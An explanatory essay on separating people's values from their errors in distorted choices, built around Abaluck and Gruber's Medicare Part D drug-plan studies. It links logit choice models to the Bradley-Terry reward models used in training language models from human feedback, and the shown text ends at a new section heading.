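# Inferring Human Values from Choices Distorted by Misperceived Risk and Cost

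## Insurance choices, utility and reward models

Economists mostly have to infer what is good for people from what they choose. This is fairly easy when people choose well. But when people misjudge costs and risks, their choices reflect both their values and their errors, and the analyst has to separate the two. Developers of artificial intelligence have the same problem, because they train language models on human judgements that may also contain errors.

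Drug insurance gives a simple case. A plan costs its buyer money in two ways. The premium is the fixed price, which the buyer knows when choosing. The out-of-pocket cost is whatever the buyer still pays for drugs during the year, and this is uncertain at the time of choice, since it depends on what the buyer turns out to need. Take two plans:

| | Premium | Expected out-of-pocket cost | Expected total |
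|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | $300 | $700 | $1,000 |
| Plan B | $400 | $400 | $800 |

Plan A looks cheaper on the day of purchase and costs $200 more over the year.

The figures are invented, but A resembles what many Americans buy. In 2006 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people over 65, added drug coverage called Part D. Private insurers sold it, so a typical enrollee could choose from more than 40 stand-alone drug plans. Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, studied 477,393 of these enrollees. On average they paid $287 in premiums and $666 out of pocket over the part of 2006 in which they had coverage.

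### What a choice reveals

Suppose a retired woman buys insurance plan A when she could have bought plan B. According to the principle of revealed preference, her choice shows that she prefers A, so A is the better plan for her by her own standards. Economists like this principle because it spares them from deciding what is good for other people. It also lets them use demand to measure how much people value a plan, since someone who pays $400 for it must value it at $400 or more.

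An economist who holds to the principle will look for a reason why A is worth an extra $200 to her. Perhaps A's insurer has better customer service, or she is short of cash in January. In the lecture slides *Asymmetric Information*, Finkelstein (2025) argues that a shortage of cash does not violate revealed preference, since a buyer who cannot currently spare another $100 really does prefer to spend it on something else.

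Finkelstein describes a model of misperception by the economist Johannes Spinnewijn, in which the value a buyer perceives in a plan, $\hat v$, equals its true value $v$ plus an error $\varepsilon$. Demand depends on $\hat v$, but welfare depends on $v$. Even if the errors average zero across the population, they average above zero among buyers, because people who overrate a plan are more likely to buy it. If the errors are also independent of true value, an analyst who infers value from demand will overstate what insurance is worth to people who have it and understate what it would be worth to people who don't. Finkelstein also asks why $v$ should count for welfare and $\hat v$ should not, a question that can't be settled with algebra.

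So the analyst needs two functions. Choice utility best predicts what a person chooses, mistakes included. Welfare utility measures how good an outcome is for the person. Cohen (2021), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, says that the standard approach in economics uses a single model for both purposes, while the behavioural approach needs a separate model for each. For example, a government considering whether to remove plan A from the menu needs choice utility to forecast which plans A's customers would buy instead, and welfare utility to judge whether those customers would be better off.

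The woman who bought A might have a choice utility in which a dollar of premium weighs five times as much as a dollar of expected out-of-pocket cost, roughly the ratio Abaluck and Gruber estimate for Medicare enrollees. Plan A then feels like 5 × 300 + 700 = 2,200 and plan B feels like 5 × 400 + 400 = 2,400, so she takes A. If her welfare utility weighs the two kinds of dollar equally, B was better for her by $200.

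Taken at face value, her behaviour is evidence that the weights should be unequal. The equal weights come from a restriction on preferences, which is an assumption the analyst makes, before looking at the choices, about what welfare utility may depend on and with what weights. A pattern of choice that violates the restrictions is a choice inconsistency. Abaluck and Gruber estimate choice utility from the data and then impose the restrictions on it to obtain welfare utility, a procedure they call "adjusted" revealed preference. Equal weighting is among the mildest restrictions, since a dollar she pays in July is much like one she paid in January. Restrictions on how much she should mind risk are harder to defend, and they need some theory first.

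### The price of risk

The comparison of A and B used averages, but an expected out-of-pocket cost of $700 can mean $100 in a good year and $2,500 in a bad one, and people buy insurance largely because they dislike that spread. In expected utility theory, a person assigns a utility to each possible outcome, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. A person is risk-averse if she prefers a certain cost of $700 to an uncertain cost that averages $700. This happens when each additional dollar of wealth adds less utility than the one before.

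Abaluck and Gruber start from a utility function of the form

$$U = -e^{-\gamma (W - C)},$$

where $W$ is wealth, $C$ is the total cost of the plan (premium plus out-of-pocket cost) and $\gamma$ is the coefficient of risk aversion. If $C$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, expected utility works out as

$$E[U] = -e^{-\gamma W}\, e^{\gamma\mu + \frac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2}.$$

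Wealth is the same whichever plan she buys, so the best plan is the one with the smallest second exponent. Dividing that exponent by $\gamma$ puts it into dollars:

$$\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sigma^2.$$

This is the mean-variance formula. The first term is the expected total cost, and the second is the cost of risk, which is half the risk-aversion coefficient times the variance. Their sum is the certain payment that would be as bad for her as the plan's uncertain cost.

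Abaluck and Gruber use a coefficient of 0.0003 per dollar in one of their welfare calculations. A person with this coefficient would refuse a coin toss that paid $1,000 on heads if tails cost her more than about $770. If the standard deviation of her drug costs is $500, the cost of risk is ½ × 0.0003 × 500² = $37.50, which is the most she would pay per year to eliminate the uncertainty. Doubling the standard deviation to $1,000 quadruples the cost of risk to $150, because the formula squares the standard deviation.

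$37.50 is small compared with the $200 gap between the plans. Risk helps to justify plan A only if A is much safer than B. Even if A carried no risk, B's costs would need a standard deviation of about $1,155 for the plans to be equally good, and B's expected out-of-pocket cost is only $400. The plan that leaves its buyer with larger bills is usually also the riskier one, and if that holds here, risk aversion counts against A.

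The derivation relies on convenient assumptions. A normal distribution allows negative drug bills, and the exponential function implies that a millionaire and a pensioner with the same $\gamma$ would pay the same to avoid a given risk. To check these assumptions, Abaluck and Gruber simulated choices with the actual distribution of drug costs and with other common utility functions, and found that the mean and variance still summarised the costs well. The formula does not determine which value of $\gamma$ is right for a given person.

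### From utilities to choice probabilities

Two people with the same prescriptions and the same menu will often buy different plans, for reasons that no dataset records. Analysts therefore add a random term to utility. In the logit choice model, the utility of option $j$ is $V_j + \varepsilon_j$, where $V_j$ depends on features that the analyst observes, such as the premium, and $\varepsilon_j$ is an independent draw from a bell-like, slightly lopsided distribution that statisticians call the Gumbel or type I extreme value distribution. The probability of choosing $j$ then rises with its utility relative to the alternatives:

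$$P(j) = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}.$$

To estimate the model, the analyst searches for the weights in $V$ that make the observed choices most probable. With only two options, dividing top and bottom by $e^{V_A}$ gives

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}},$$

so only the difference between the two utilities matters.

Suppose that every $100 of premium lowers $V$ by 0.5 and every $100 of expected out-of-pocket cost lowers it by 0.1. Then $V_A = -2.2$ and $V_B = -2.4$, and the buyer picks A 55 percent of the time. If every $100 of either cost lowers $V$ by 0.5, the utilities are −5 and −4, and the buyer picks A 27 percent of the time. Because of the random term, even buyers who weigh every dollar correctly would thus choose the plan with the higher expected total cost about one time in four. A single purchase of plan A is therefore weak evidence of a distortion, and showing one requires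 frequencies over many thousands of choices.

The two-option formula has a second life in machine learning. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model of paired comparisons in which every item has a strength $p_i > 0$ and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and the probability becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}},$$

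which is the logit formula with $r$ in place of $V$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly classes it as a binary logit model, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) derives it from the same Gumbel noise. In AI the items are usually two answers to the same prompt, and $r$ is the score that a reward model assigns to each. A reward model is a model that developers train on human judgements to score the outputs of an AI system. A score gap of 0.2 between two answers means that a human judge should prefer the higher-scoring one 55 percent of the time, just as with the plans.

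Reinforcement learning from human feedback made reward models common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the process. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a reward model to these comparisons by maximum likelihood, as an economist would fit a logit model to purchases of insurance plans. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. The method became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages, which also include training on example answers and on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

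Developers therefore estimate a reward model as a choice utility, from what people picked, errors included, but use it as a welfare utility, treating a higher score as a better answer. An insurer who designed plans in the same way, by maximising the choice utility of people like the buyer of plan A, would end up selling plans with low premiums and large pharmacy bills. Lambert is wary of inferring preferences from choices, and notes that even the visual display of the options can influence what people prefer.

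### Identification and misspecification

Identification means that the assumptions and enough data together single out one answer. Finkelstein gives the example of a person who has made no insurance claims for years and still buys very comprehensive health cover. He may be making a mistake, be very risk-averse, or know something about his health that the analyst does not, and more years of the same records may not be enough to distinguish these explanations. Plan A raises a similar doubt. Someone who needs no drugs pays $300 under A and $400 under B, so if a buyer rightly expects a healthy year, A is a good choice and the analyst's estimate of $700 is wrong. The doubt disappears only if one plan costs more than another at every level of medical spending.

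Misspecification is an error in the assumed model of how people choose. Cohen discusses a study by Benjamin Handel and Jonathan Kolstad of employees choosing between a comprehensive health plan and one with a high deductible, the amount that patients pay themselves before coverage begins. Most chose the comprehensive plan even where it looked like the worse deal. A model in which only costs and risk matter can explain this only by a strong aversion to risk. Handel and Kolstad also surveyed the employees about what they knew of the plans. Once they allowed for gaps in that knowledge, their estimates of risk aversion and of the harm from moving everyone to the high-deductible plan changed a great deal. Unlike a failure of identification, misspecification can produce a single, precise answer that is wrong, and more data will only make that answer look more certain.

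### Four views

Abaluck and Gruber think that choices like the purchase of plan A can reveal what is good for the chooser. They think an analyst who imposes a few modest restrictions on what a person can reasonably want can recover welfare utility even from badly distorted choices. A 2016 reply to them under the same title, *Choice inconsistencies among the elderly*, supports the view that many apparent mistakes are the analyst's own errors, since a model without psychological biases can account for the same purchases. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, whose approach Cohen summarises, would let the analyst exclude choices that look distorted and defer to the rest. The most pessimistic view, which draws on an impossibility result from AI research, is that values cannot be recovered from choices at all, because the same behaviour always fits many different combinations of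 values and errors.

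## The view that restrictions on preferences can recover welfare

Insurance is a good place to test whether distorted choices can still reveal welfare, because an insurance plan is mostly a schedule of payments. An analyst who knows which drugs a person took can work out what she would have paid under every plan she could have chosen. Abaluck and Gruber's method relies on this calculation, which nobody can do for cars or houses.

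### Medicare Part D in 2006

Congress created Medicare Part D in 2003, and insurers offered 1,429 stand-alone drug plans nationwide in 2006, its first year. Every plan had to be worth at least as much, on average, as a standard plan. The standard plan paid nothing towards the first $250 of a year's drug costs, then 75 percent of costs up to a limit, nothing in a wide range above that limit (the coverage gap, or "donut hole"), and 95 percent of costs beyond $5,100. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 abolished the gap from 2025. More than 90 percent of enrollees in 2006 had a different plan, such as one with no deductible or one that also paid in the gap.

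The prescription records came from Wolters Kluwer, which passes electronic claims from pharmacies to insurers and handled almost a third of such claims in the United States. Abaluck and Gruber began with 1.53 million older people who had Part D claims, leaving out anyone with employer coverage or a low-income subsidy. The records listed each person's insurer but not her plan, so Abaluck and Gruber inferred the plan from her copayments at the pharmacy. They matched about half of the people to at least one plan. For 43 percent of that half, more than one plan fitted, and they picked one at random in proportion to the plans' national enrolment. Further exclusions left a final sample of 477,393 people, three-fifths of them women, with an average age of almost 75. They averaged 34 claims and $1,711 of drug spending a year.

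Wrong guesses about who held which plan could make people look careless about costs. But when Abaluck and Gruber re-estimated their main model using only people whose copayments matched just one plan, the results hardly changed.

They then built a cost calculator, modelled on the one on Medicare's website. It applies the deductible, copayments and drug list of each plan in a person's county to her prescriptions, and returns what she would have paid out of pocket under each plan. The calculator assumes that she would have filled the same prescriptions under any plan. That isn't quite true, since people buy fewer drugs when they pay more for them. In the study's earlier 2009 working paper version, Abaluck and Gruber estimate that the resulting error is only about $21, even for a switch from very generous to very stingy cost sharing.

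Risk is harder to measure, because the records show only one year's outcome per person. To estimate what else might have happened, they sorted people into 1,000 cells by their total drug spending in 2005 and their supplies of branded and generic drugs. For each person, they then took 200 people from the same cell and ran those people's 2006 prescriptions through every plan. The spread of the 200 results under each plan is the estimate of how risky that plan was for that person.

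The choices look poor even before any modelling. Only 12.2 percent of people chose the cheapest plan available to them, counting both premium and out-of-pocket cost. By switching to it, the average person could have saved 30.9 percent of her total spending, or nearly $300 on the sample's average of $953. These figures use the drugs people took in 2006, which they could not fully have foreseen, but the choices look worse when judged by the drugs they took in 2005. Some insurers may also have set low premiums in 2006 to attract customers, and with 2007 premiums the average saving falls to 25 percent.

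A cautious buyer might pay extra for a safer plan, so Abaluck and Gruber counted only savings from plans no riskier than the one the person held. More than 70 percent of people could still have chosen a cheaper plan, and the typical saving was 23.3 percent.

At almost every level of drug spending, about 10 percent of people bought gap coverage. Someone at the 10th percentile of spending was unlikely to reach the gap, but was as likely to buy the coverage as someone at the 85th. These buyers seem to have liked gap coverage in general without working out what it would do for them.

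### From expected utility to a logit model

The mean-variance formula, $\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sigma^2$, ranks plans for a buyer who makes no mistakes. Abaluck and Gruber turn it into an equation that they can also fit to the purchases of people who make mistakes. They start from the expected utility behind the formula, $u(\mu,\sigma^2)$, which assumes that costs are normally distributed and that buyers have constant absolute risk aversion (they dislike a given risk equally at any level of wealth).

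This exponential function is curved, and a standard logit model adds up its terms in a straight line. So they approximate the curve near some reference plan with mean $\mu_0$, variance $\sigma_0^2$ and utility $u_0$. The slope of $u$ with respect to $\mu$ is $\gamma u$, and its slope with respect to $\sigma^2$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 u$, which gives

$$u \approx u_0 + \gamma u_0(\mu - \mu_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 u_0(\sigma^2 - \sigma_0^2).$$

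Utility is negative here, so $k = -\gamma u_0$ is a positive number. Terms that are the same for every plan cannot affect the choice, and without them the expression becomes

$$u \approx -k\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma k\sigma^2.$$

The approximation does not change the ranking of any two plans, since this is just the mean-variance formula multiplied by $-k$.

Splitting $\mu$ into the premium $\pi$ and the expected out-of-pocket cost $m$, giving each its own coefficient, and adding plan features, quality and a random term produces the logit model for person $i$ and plan $j$:

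$$u_{ij} = \beta_0\pi_j + \beta_1 m_{ij} + \beta_2\sigma_{ij}^2 + \lambda x_j + \delta q_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $x_j$ stands for the plan's financial features: its deductible, whether it covers all drugs or only generics in the gap, and the average share of costs it pays between the deductible and the gap. Quality, $q_j$, includes the customer ratings that Medicare compiles and how many of the 100 most popular drugs the plan covers.

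For a buyer who follows the theory, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ both equal $-k$, $\beta_2$ equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma k$, and $\lambda$ is zero. Her risk aversion is therefore $\gamma = 2\beta_2/\beta_1$. The ratios between the coefficients matter, but the size of any single one means little because it depends on how much of the choice is random. If all of them doubled, the buyer would have the same tastes and choose less erratically.

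### The three restrictions

The equation allows choices that the theory rules out. Abaluck and Gruber then state what a fully informed person's coefficients should look like.

Someone choosing an insurance plan should give equal weight to premiums and expected out-of-pocket costs, so that $\beta_0 = \beta_1$. If she will pay only 50 cents in premium to avoid a dollar of expected out-of-pocket cost, then some other plan with the same risk would probably leave her with more money.

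She should give no weight to a plan's financial features beyond their effect on her costs, so $\lambda = 0$. A deductible is unpleasant because it costs money, and the calculator has already counted that money, so if she pays another $80 to avoid the deductible, she is paying for the same thing twice.

She should also dislike variance, so that $\beta_2 < 0$. This restriction fixes the sign of $\beta_2$ but not how much she should dislike risk.

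Abaluck and Gruber concede that one can always write down preferences that violate these restrictions, but they claim that the usual utility functions satisfy them, at least approximately. To violate them, a person would need unusual tastes, such as wanting gap coverage for reasons unrelated to whether she will ever reach the gap.

The simulations that Abaluck and Gruber used to check the formula also show how large a false violation it could create. For simulated buyers who never made mistakes and had a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.0003, the estimated premium coefficient was 1.06 times the out-of-pocket coefficient. For the most risk-averse buyers they simulated, it was 1.23 times as large. So a ratio slightly above one would not prove that buyers made mistakes, but a ratio of two or more would be hard to attribute to the formula.

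### The estimates

For actual purchases the ratio is 5.4. Abaluck and Gruber estimated the model on 95,742 people, and their fullest version, which controls for the brand of insurer in each state, gives these coefficients:

| Change in the plan | Coefficient | Equivalent change in premium |
|---|---|---|
| $100 more premium | −0.5218 | $100 |
| $100 more out-of-pocket cost | −0.0967 | $19 |
| $100 more deductible | −0.1674 | $32 |
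| Full coverage in the gap | 1.865 | −$357 |
| Generic coverage in the gap | 0.2700 | −$52 |
| One more popular drug on the list | 0.0644 | −$12 |

The last column divides each coefficient by the premium coefficient. It shows that buyers treated $100 of out-of-pocket cost as if it were $19 of premium, and acted as if full gap coverage were worth $357 beyond what it saved them.

Plans A and B from the earlier example show what this does to a choice. Plan A has a premium of $300 and an expected out-of-pocket cost of $700, and plan B has $400 of each. If they are alike in everything else,

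$$V_A = -0.5218 \times 3 - 0.0967 \times 7 = -2.242,$$
$$V_B = -0.5218 \times 4 - 0.0967 \times 4 = -2.474.$$

The difference of 0.232 means that about 56 percent of buyers choose A. With equal weights, B is better for them by $200.

The two cost coefficients come from different comparisons. Everyone who buys a given plan in a given state pays the same premium, so the premium coefficient depends on how sales differ between an insurer's cheaper and more expensive plans. Out-of-pocket costs vary from person to person within a plan, so their coefficient depends on how much more often people choose a plan that covers the drugs they take. They choose such plans only slightly more often. An insurer might charge more where it expects strong demand, which would make buyers look less sensitive to premiums than they are. In that case the true ratio is higher than 5.4.

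The ratio depends on what else is in the model. When Abaluck and Gruber left out deductibles, gap coverage and the other financial features, it was only about two. This fits their explanation that people respond to a plan's advertised features and neglect what those features would mean for them personally. If the model omits the features, its estimate of the response to out-of-pocket costs includes some of the response to the features. Still, "more than five times" comes from one specification, and a reader who distrusts the controls should trust the direction of the gap more than its size.

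Measurement error is another possible explanation, since noise in a variable usually pulls its coefficient towards zero. Abaluck and Gruber estimated a version in which people know more about their future prescriptions than can be predicted from their past ones, and the ratio fell only to 4.4. They also added various errors to the simulated choices. Errors that affected whole plans could produce large coefficients on features, but the signs were erratic; for example, simulated buyers appeared to like deductibles. Finally, gap coverage saved people an average of about $99 out of pocket, so even if the calculator had missed all of that saving, it could not explain the coverage's estimated value of more than $300.

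The evidence on risk is weaker. The variance coefficient is indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, it implies that a person whose drug costs have a standard deviation of $500 would pay about two cents a year to eliminate the uncertainty, compared with $37.50 if their risk-aversion coefficient were 0.0003. Abaluck and Gruber trust this finding least of the three, partly because it changes when they allow for private information.

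### How they compute the 27 percent loss

The estimated equation is choice utility. To say how much people lost, Abaluck and Gruber convert it into welfare utility and compare plans in dollars:

1. They replace the out-of-pocket coefficient with the premium coefficient, so that both kinds of dollar count equally.
2. They delete the terms for deductibles, gap coverage and cost sharing, along with the random term. The terms for variance and quality stay.
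3. They divide everything by the premium coefficient, which turns utility into dollars. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, the result for each person and plan is

$$K_{ij} = \pi_j + m_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sigma_{ij}^2 - \frac{\delta}{|\beta_0|}\,q_j.$$

4. For each person, they find the plan on her menu with the lowest $K$ and subtract its $K$ from that of the plan she bought.
5. They average these losses and express them as a share of total costs. The answer is about 27 percent.

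If plans A and B have equal risk and quality, $K$ is $1,000 for A and $800 for B. Out of 100 people with this menu, 56 buy A and lose $200 each. Their combined loss is $11,200, or 12 percent of the $91,200 that all 100 people spend. Real menus had more than 40 plans and therefore more ways to lose money.

Abaluck and Gruber write in the abstract of their 2011 paper that welfare would be 27 percent higher under rational choice, but the figure is a share of spending, equal to about $257 at the sample's average costs. It is smaller than the 30.9 percent saving from the cheapest plans because those plans had slightly lower quality ratings. When they imposed a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.0003 in place of the tiny one they had estimated, the figure rose only to 27.6 percent, because the cheapest plans protected people about as well as the plans they bought.

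So the estimated tastes move the answer by only a few percentage points. Most of the 27 percent comes from the calculator and from the decision to count all dollars equally. Errors in the logit coefficients therefore can't change the result much, but the purchases also provide little evidence for it. Someone who thinks, as critics argued in 2016, that the deleted terms reflect something people really value will not accept the number, however precisely the model fits.

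The calculation also holds premiums and plans fixed. If every enrollee switched to her best plan, insurers would change what they offer. Abaluck and Gruber estimate that the share of people with gap coverage would fall by 40 percent, so the insurer Humana would have lost many customers. They present the 27 percent as the most that people in the existing market could gain from perfect information and perfect reasoning.

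### Which dollar is the true one?

Equal weighting requires the two cost coefficients to be the same, but it doesn't determine which is right. Buyers who react five times as strongly to premiums as to out-of-pocket costs may be neglecting out-of-pocket costs, exaggerating premiums, or both. Abaluck and Gruber assume that the premium coefficient shows what a dollar is worth to a fully informed person.

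The assumption is plausible because premiums are printed, whereas out-of-pocket costs take work to predict. In an appendix to the working paper, Abaluck and Gruber also estimate a model in which people weigh every dollar they notice correctly but overlook almost 80 percent of the variation in out-of-pocket costs. For example, someone might check whether a plan covers one of her drugs and forget about the other four. If people do this, the premium coefficient is the right one. But the model assumes that people weigh premiums correctly, so it can't be evidence that they do. People might overreact to premiums precisely because the number is printed in front of them.

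For plans that differ only in cost, the question doesn't matter, because B beats A by $200 either way. It matters once plans also differ in quality, because the analyst has to convert quality into dollars. The coefficient on one additional popular drug is 0.0644. Dividing by the premium coefficient makes that drug worth $12, and dividing by the out-of-pocket coefficient makes it worth $67. The dollar value of every other measure of quality grows by the same factor of 5.4.

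Suppose that plan A's insurer has better customer service, and that buyers will pay $60 more in premium to get it. If the premium coefficient is right, the service is worth $60 and B is still better by $140. If the out-of-pocket coefficient is right, the service is worth $324 and A is better by $124. Both cases are consistent with the same purchases and the same restriction of equal weights.

It is hard to say whether the 27 percent would rise or fall under the other assumption. Cheap plans with poor ratings would look worse, so people would have lost less by not buying them. But highly rated plans would look much better, so people who passed them over would have lost more than it now seems.

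The choice of coefficient also affects forecasts of how people would behave without the distortion. If they gave both costs the weight they now give premiums, 26 percent would still choose plan A. If they gave both the weight they now give out-of-pocket costs, 45 percent would.

### Would fewer plans help?

In a 2006 survey, 60 percent of seniors agreed that Medicare should pick a handful of good plans to make choosing easier. In standard theory, limiting their options this way can only hurt them, because a person who chooses well loses nothing by having another option. But for people who make mistakes, shortening the menu may remove more bad choices than good ones.

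The 2009 and 2011 versions of the study differ most on this point. In the abstract of the 2009 working paper, Abaluck and Gruber conclude that limiting people to the three plans with the lowest average cost in their state would probably have raised welfare. They used choice utility to predict which of the three plans each person would buy, then used welfare utility to judge the outcome.

They also had to decide what the random term means. It might be noise, or it might stand for something that the buyer values and the analyst can't see. If it is real value, the expected welfare from a menu, in units of utility and up to a constant, is

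$$\sum_j P(j)\,(V^*_j - V_j) + \ln\sum_k e^{V_k},$$

where $V_j$ is the observable part of choice utility, $V^*_j$ is the observable part of welfare utility and $P(j)$ is the probability of choosing plan $j$. The logarithm is what the menu would be worth if people made no mistakes. The sum corrects for mistakes by replacing the utility that guided each choice with the utility that it delivers.

In the example of Plans A and B, the effect of removing A from the menu depends on whether the random term is noise or real preference. If it is noise, the removal saves the average buyer about $112, which is 56 percent of $200. If it is real, the removal costs her about $20, because many people who bought A had an unseen reason to prefer it. By the formula, the freedom to act on such reasons is worth about $132, slightly more than the $112 that the mistakes cost.

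The logit model tends to exaggerate this value because it treats every additional plan as new in some way, even one that nearly copies an existing plan. By comparing states with different numbers of plans, Abaluck and Gruber estimated that the model overstated the loss from cutting a menu of 47 plans to three by almost $300. The three-plan menu raised welfare by an average of 16.7 percent when they left out the random term and brand preferences, 13.8 percent when they counted brand preferences, and 14.1 percent when they counted the random term after correcting for the exaggeration.

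Despite the average gain, welfare fell for 32 percent of people. It rose for about half and stayed the same for the rest. The short menu excluded the only plan with full coverage in the gap, which hurt some of the sickest people. The gain also depended on keeping the right plans, since welfare fell when three plans were picked at random.

In their 2011 paper, Abaluck and Gruber drop the claim from the abstract and call restricting the menu "a more difficult question". They still find large gains if policymakers keep only plans that no other plan beats on both cost and risk. But they doubt policymakers could identify those plans, and warn that a shorter menu might weaken competition between insurers. They are probably right to be more cautious. A regulator with the previous year's claims could work out which plans had been cheapest on average, but the simulation does not model how insurers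 would respond once they knew the rule.

In both versions, the simulated buyers make the same kinds of mistake on a short menu as on a long one. If people think more clearly with fewer plans to compare, the true gains would be larger.

### Differences between people

Estimating one set of coefficients for everyone could hide differences between people who choose well and people who choose badly. Abaluck and Gruber therefore estimated the model separately by sex, age and level of drug spending, and found the same three inconsistencies in every group. They also estimated a version in which each person has her own coefficients, drawn from normal distributions. The premium coefficient averages −0.735 with a standard deviation of 0.266, so people differ a lot in how strongly they react to premiums. The out-of-pocket coefficient averages −0.119 and hardly varies.

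If those distributions are right, only about one person in a hundred reacts to premiums as weakly as the average person reacts to out-of-pocket costs, so nearly everyone neglects out-of-pocket costs. Allowing for these differences did not change the welfare results much either, but the normal distribution is an assumption and would tend to hide a small group of people who choose well.

### Learning over time

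The 2006 choices were the first under Part D. A team led by the economist Jonathan Ketcham argued in 2012 that people had mostly corrected their early mistakes by switching plans for 2007. If so, the 27 percent figure would mostly reflect confusion in the program's first year.

Abaluck and Gruber (2013), in *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance*, tested this with a 20 percent sample of everyone in Part D from 2006 to 2009. Official records identified each person's plan, which the earlier study had to guess. With these records, they could also check the calculator, whose predictions differed from people's actual out-of-pocket costs by an average of $33, on a mean of $890.

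The choices did not improve. The share of people in the plan with the lowest predicted cost was 11 percent in 2006, 8 percent in 2007, 9 percent in 2008 and 2 percent in 2009. Potential savings dipped in 2007, as Ketcham's team had found, but largely because one unusually cheap plan left the market. Measured against the second-cheapest plan, potential savings grew every year and nearly doubled by 2009. Ketcham's team had also found that 54 percent of returning enrollees switched plans, but in the official data fewer than 10 percent did. Abaluck and Gruber suspect that the team's small set of plans was unrepresentative, but they could not be sure because they could not reproduce its results.

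Most people kept the same plan as premiums and coverage changed. This inertia accounts for only about a third of the estimated welfare loss. People who made a new choice still chose inconsistently.

Following people over time also requires more judgements about what counts as welfare. A person may stay in a plan because switching is a real nuisance, or because she never looks at the alternatives. She may favour a famous insurer because its service is good, or because the name is familiar. In their main calculation, Abaluck and Gruber leave inertia and brand preference out of welfare, except for the part of brand preference that quality ratings explain. They argue that changing a drug plan, unlike changing a health plan, doesn't mean finding a new doctor. They admit that their results are sensitive to the treatment of brands. In support of their choice, people showed little lasting attachment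 to particular brands apart from inertia, though some consistently preferred popular ones.

### Smaller menus in practice

Abaluck and Gruber (2022), in *When Less is More*, tested shorter menus using real health plan choices by school employees in Oregon. From 2008 the state negotiated the plans, and each of roughly 240 districts decided which of them to offer. A district could offer at most four until 2012, when the state lifted the limit. Abaluck and Gruber compared employees' choices across districts and years. Because the state set the premiums, a longer menu in one district could not change prices there through competition, which made it easier to isolate the menu's effect on employees.

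Fewer than half of the employees picked the cheapest plan, even though many had only two to four options. The average employee could have saved more than $500, about a fifth of what they spent on premiums and care. People in districts with smaller menus lost less, and lifting the four-plan limit cost employees about $150 each. District officials had evidently done better than chance at choosing which plans to leave out, which partly answers the doubt Abaluck and Gruber expressed in 2011.

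The popular explanation for such results is choice overload, the idea that people reason worse when they have too many options. Abaluck and Gruber tested this idea by checking whether employees weighed plans differently on longer menus, and they rejected it. The longer menus contained worse plans on average, and employees failed to avoid them.

*Physician Trainees’ Decision Making and Information Processing* illustrates the distinction with an experiment in which 70 highly numerate medical trainees looked for the cheapest drug plan. They found it 67 percent of the time among three plans and 33 percent of the time among nine. Guessing would succeed 33 percent of the time with three plans and 11 percent with nine, so the trainees did about twice as well as chance on the shorter menu and three times as well on the longer one. Their lower success rate with nine plans therefore doesn't by itself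 show overload. A person can search just as well as before and still miss the best plan more often when there are more plans to choose from.

Better information did not work well in Oregon, though it seems a gentler remedy than removing plans and leaves the final choice to the person. *Improving the Quality of Choices in Health Insurance Markets* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2016) reports a randomised trial there of software that recommended plans to employees. The software had little effect, largely because people avoided the recommendations. Those who switched plans also tended to choose one listed near their old plan on the comparison sheet, with little regard for how much it would save them. Abaluck and Gruber call this "approximate inertia" and estimate that it is half as strong as the tendency not to switch at all. It makes new information less effective, but it can't keep anyone in a plan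 that the district has removed.

The Oregon results have an advantage over the Medicare simulations because a fall in what people pay can be observed without a welfare utility. Concluding that people were better off still requires judging what else they lost. Health plans differ in more than money. The insurer Kaiser, for instance, sends its patients only to its own doctors and hospitals. Abaluck and Gruber find large inconsistencies after controlling for other aspects of the plans, but an employee who pays $500 more to keep her doctor has not obviously made a mistake. Equal weighting is easier to defend for drug plans because they mostly provide money for prescriptions.

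## The view that apparent mistakes are the analyst's errors

Drug plans differ in more than money, though. A plan's network may include the pharmacy on the buyer's street, or its insurer may require paperwork before paying for one of her drugs. Suppose the woman who bought plan A (a $300 premium and $700 of expected out-of-pocket cost) chose it because she can use her local pharmacy, which is worth $250 to her. Plan B is $200 cheaper over the year, so she is $50 better off with A. An analyst with no data on pharmacies will record her choice as a $200 mistake.

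Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2015), in *Which Models Can We Trust to Evaluate Consumer Decision Making?*, argue that much of what Abaluck and Gruber call choice inconsistency could be the analyst's error. A test of whether buyers weigh premiums and out-of-pocket costs equally assumes that the analyst has written down the right utility function and measured everything in it. If the test fails, buyers may be choosing badly, or that assumption may be false. The *American Economic Review* published the final version of the paper in 2016, with a reply in the same issue.

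Under the restrictions, coverage in the gap has value only through its effect on the mean and variance of a year's costs. But it also spreads drug bills more evenly over the months, and Ketcham and colleagues point out that this may matter to retired people on a fixed monthly income. Part of the $357 that buyers seemed to overpay for full gap coverage could be the price of that benefit.

Abaluck and Gruber tried several other utility functions in 2011. Their critics answer that these are a tiny share of the functions a rational buyer could have. In their reply, Abaluck and Gruber ask for a utility function with realistic risk aversion under which people who choose well would appear to make mistakes as large as those in the data. The request is fair, but the critics do not produce such a function and instead look for signs that the model is wrong.

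### Better data and a corrected figure

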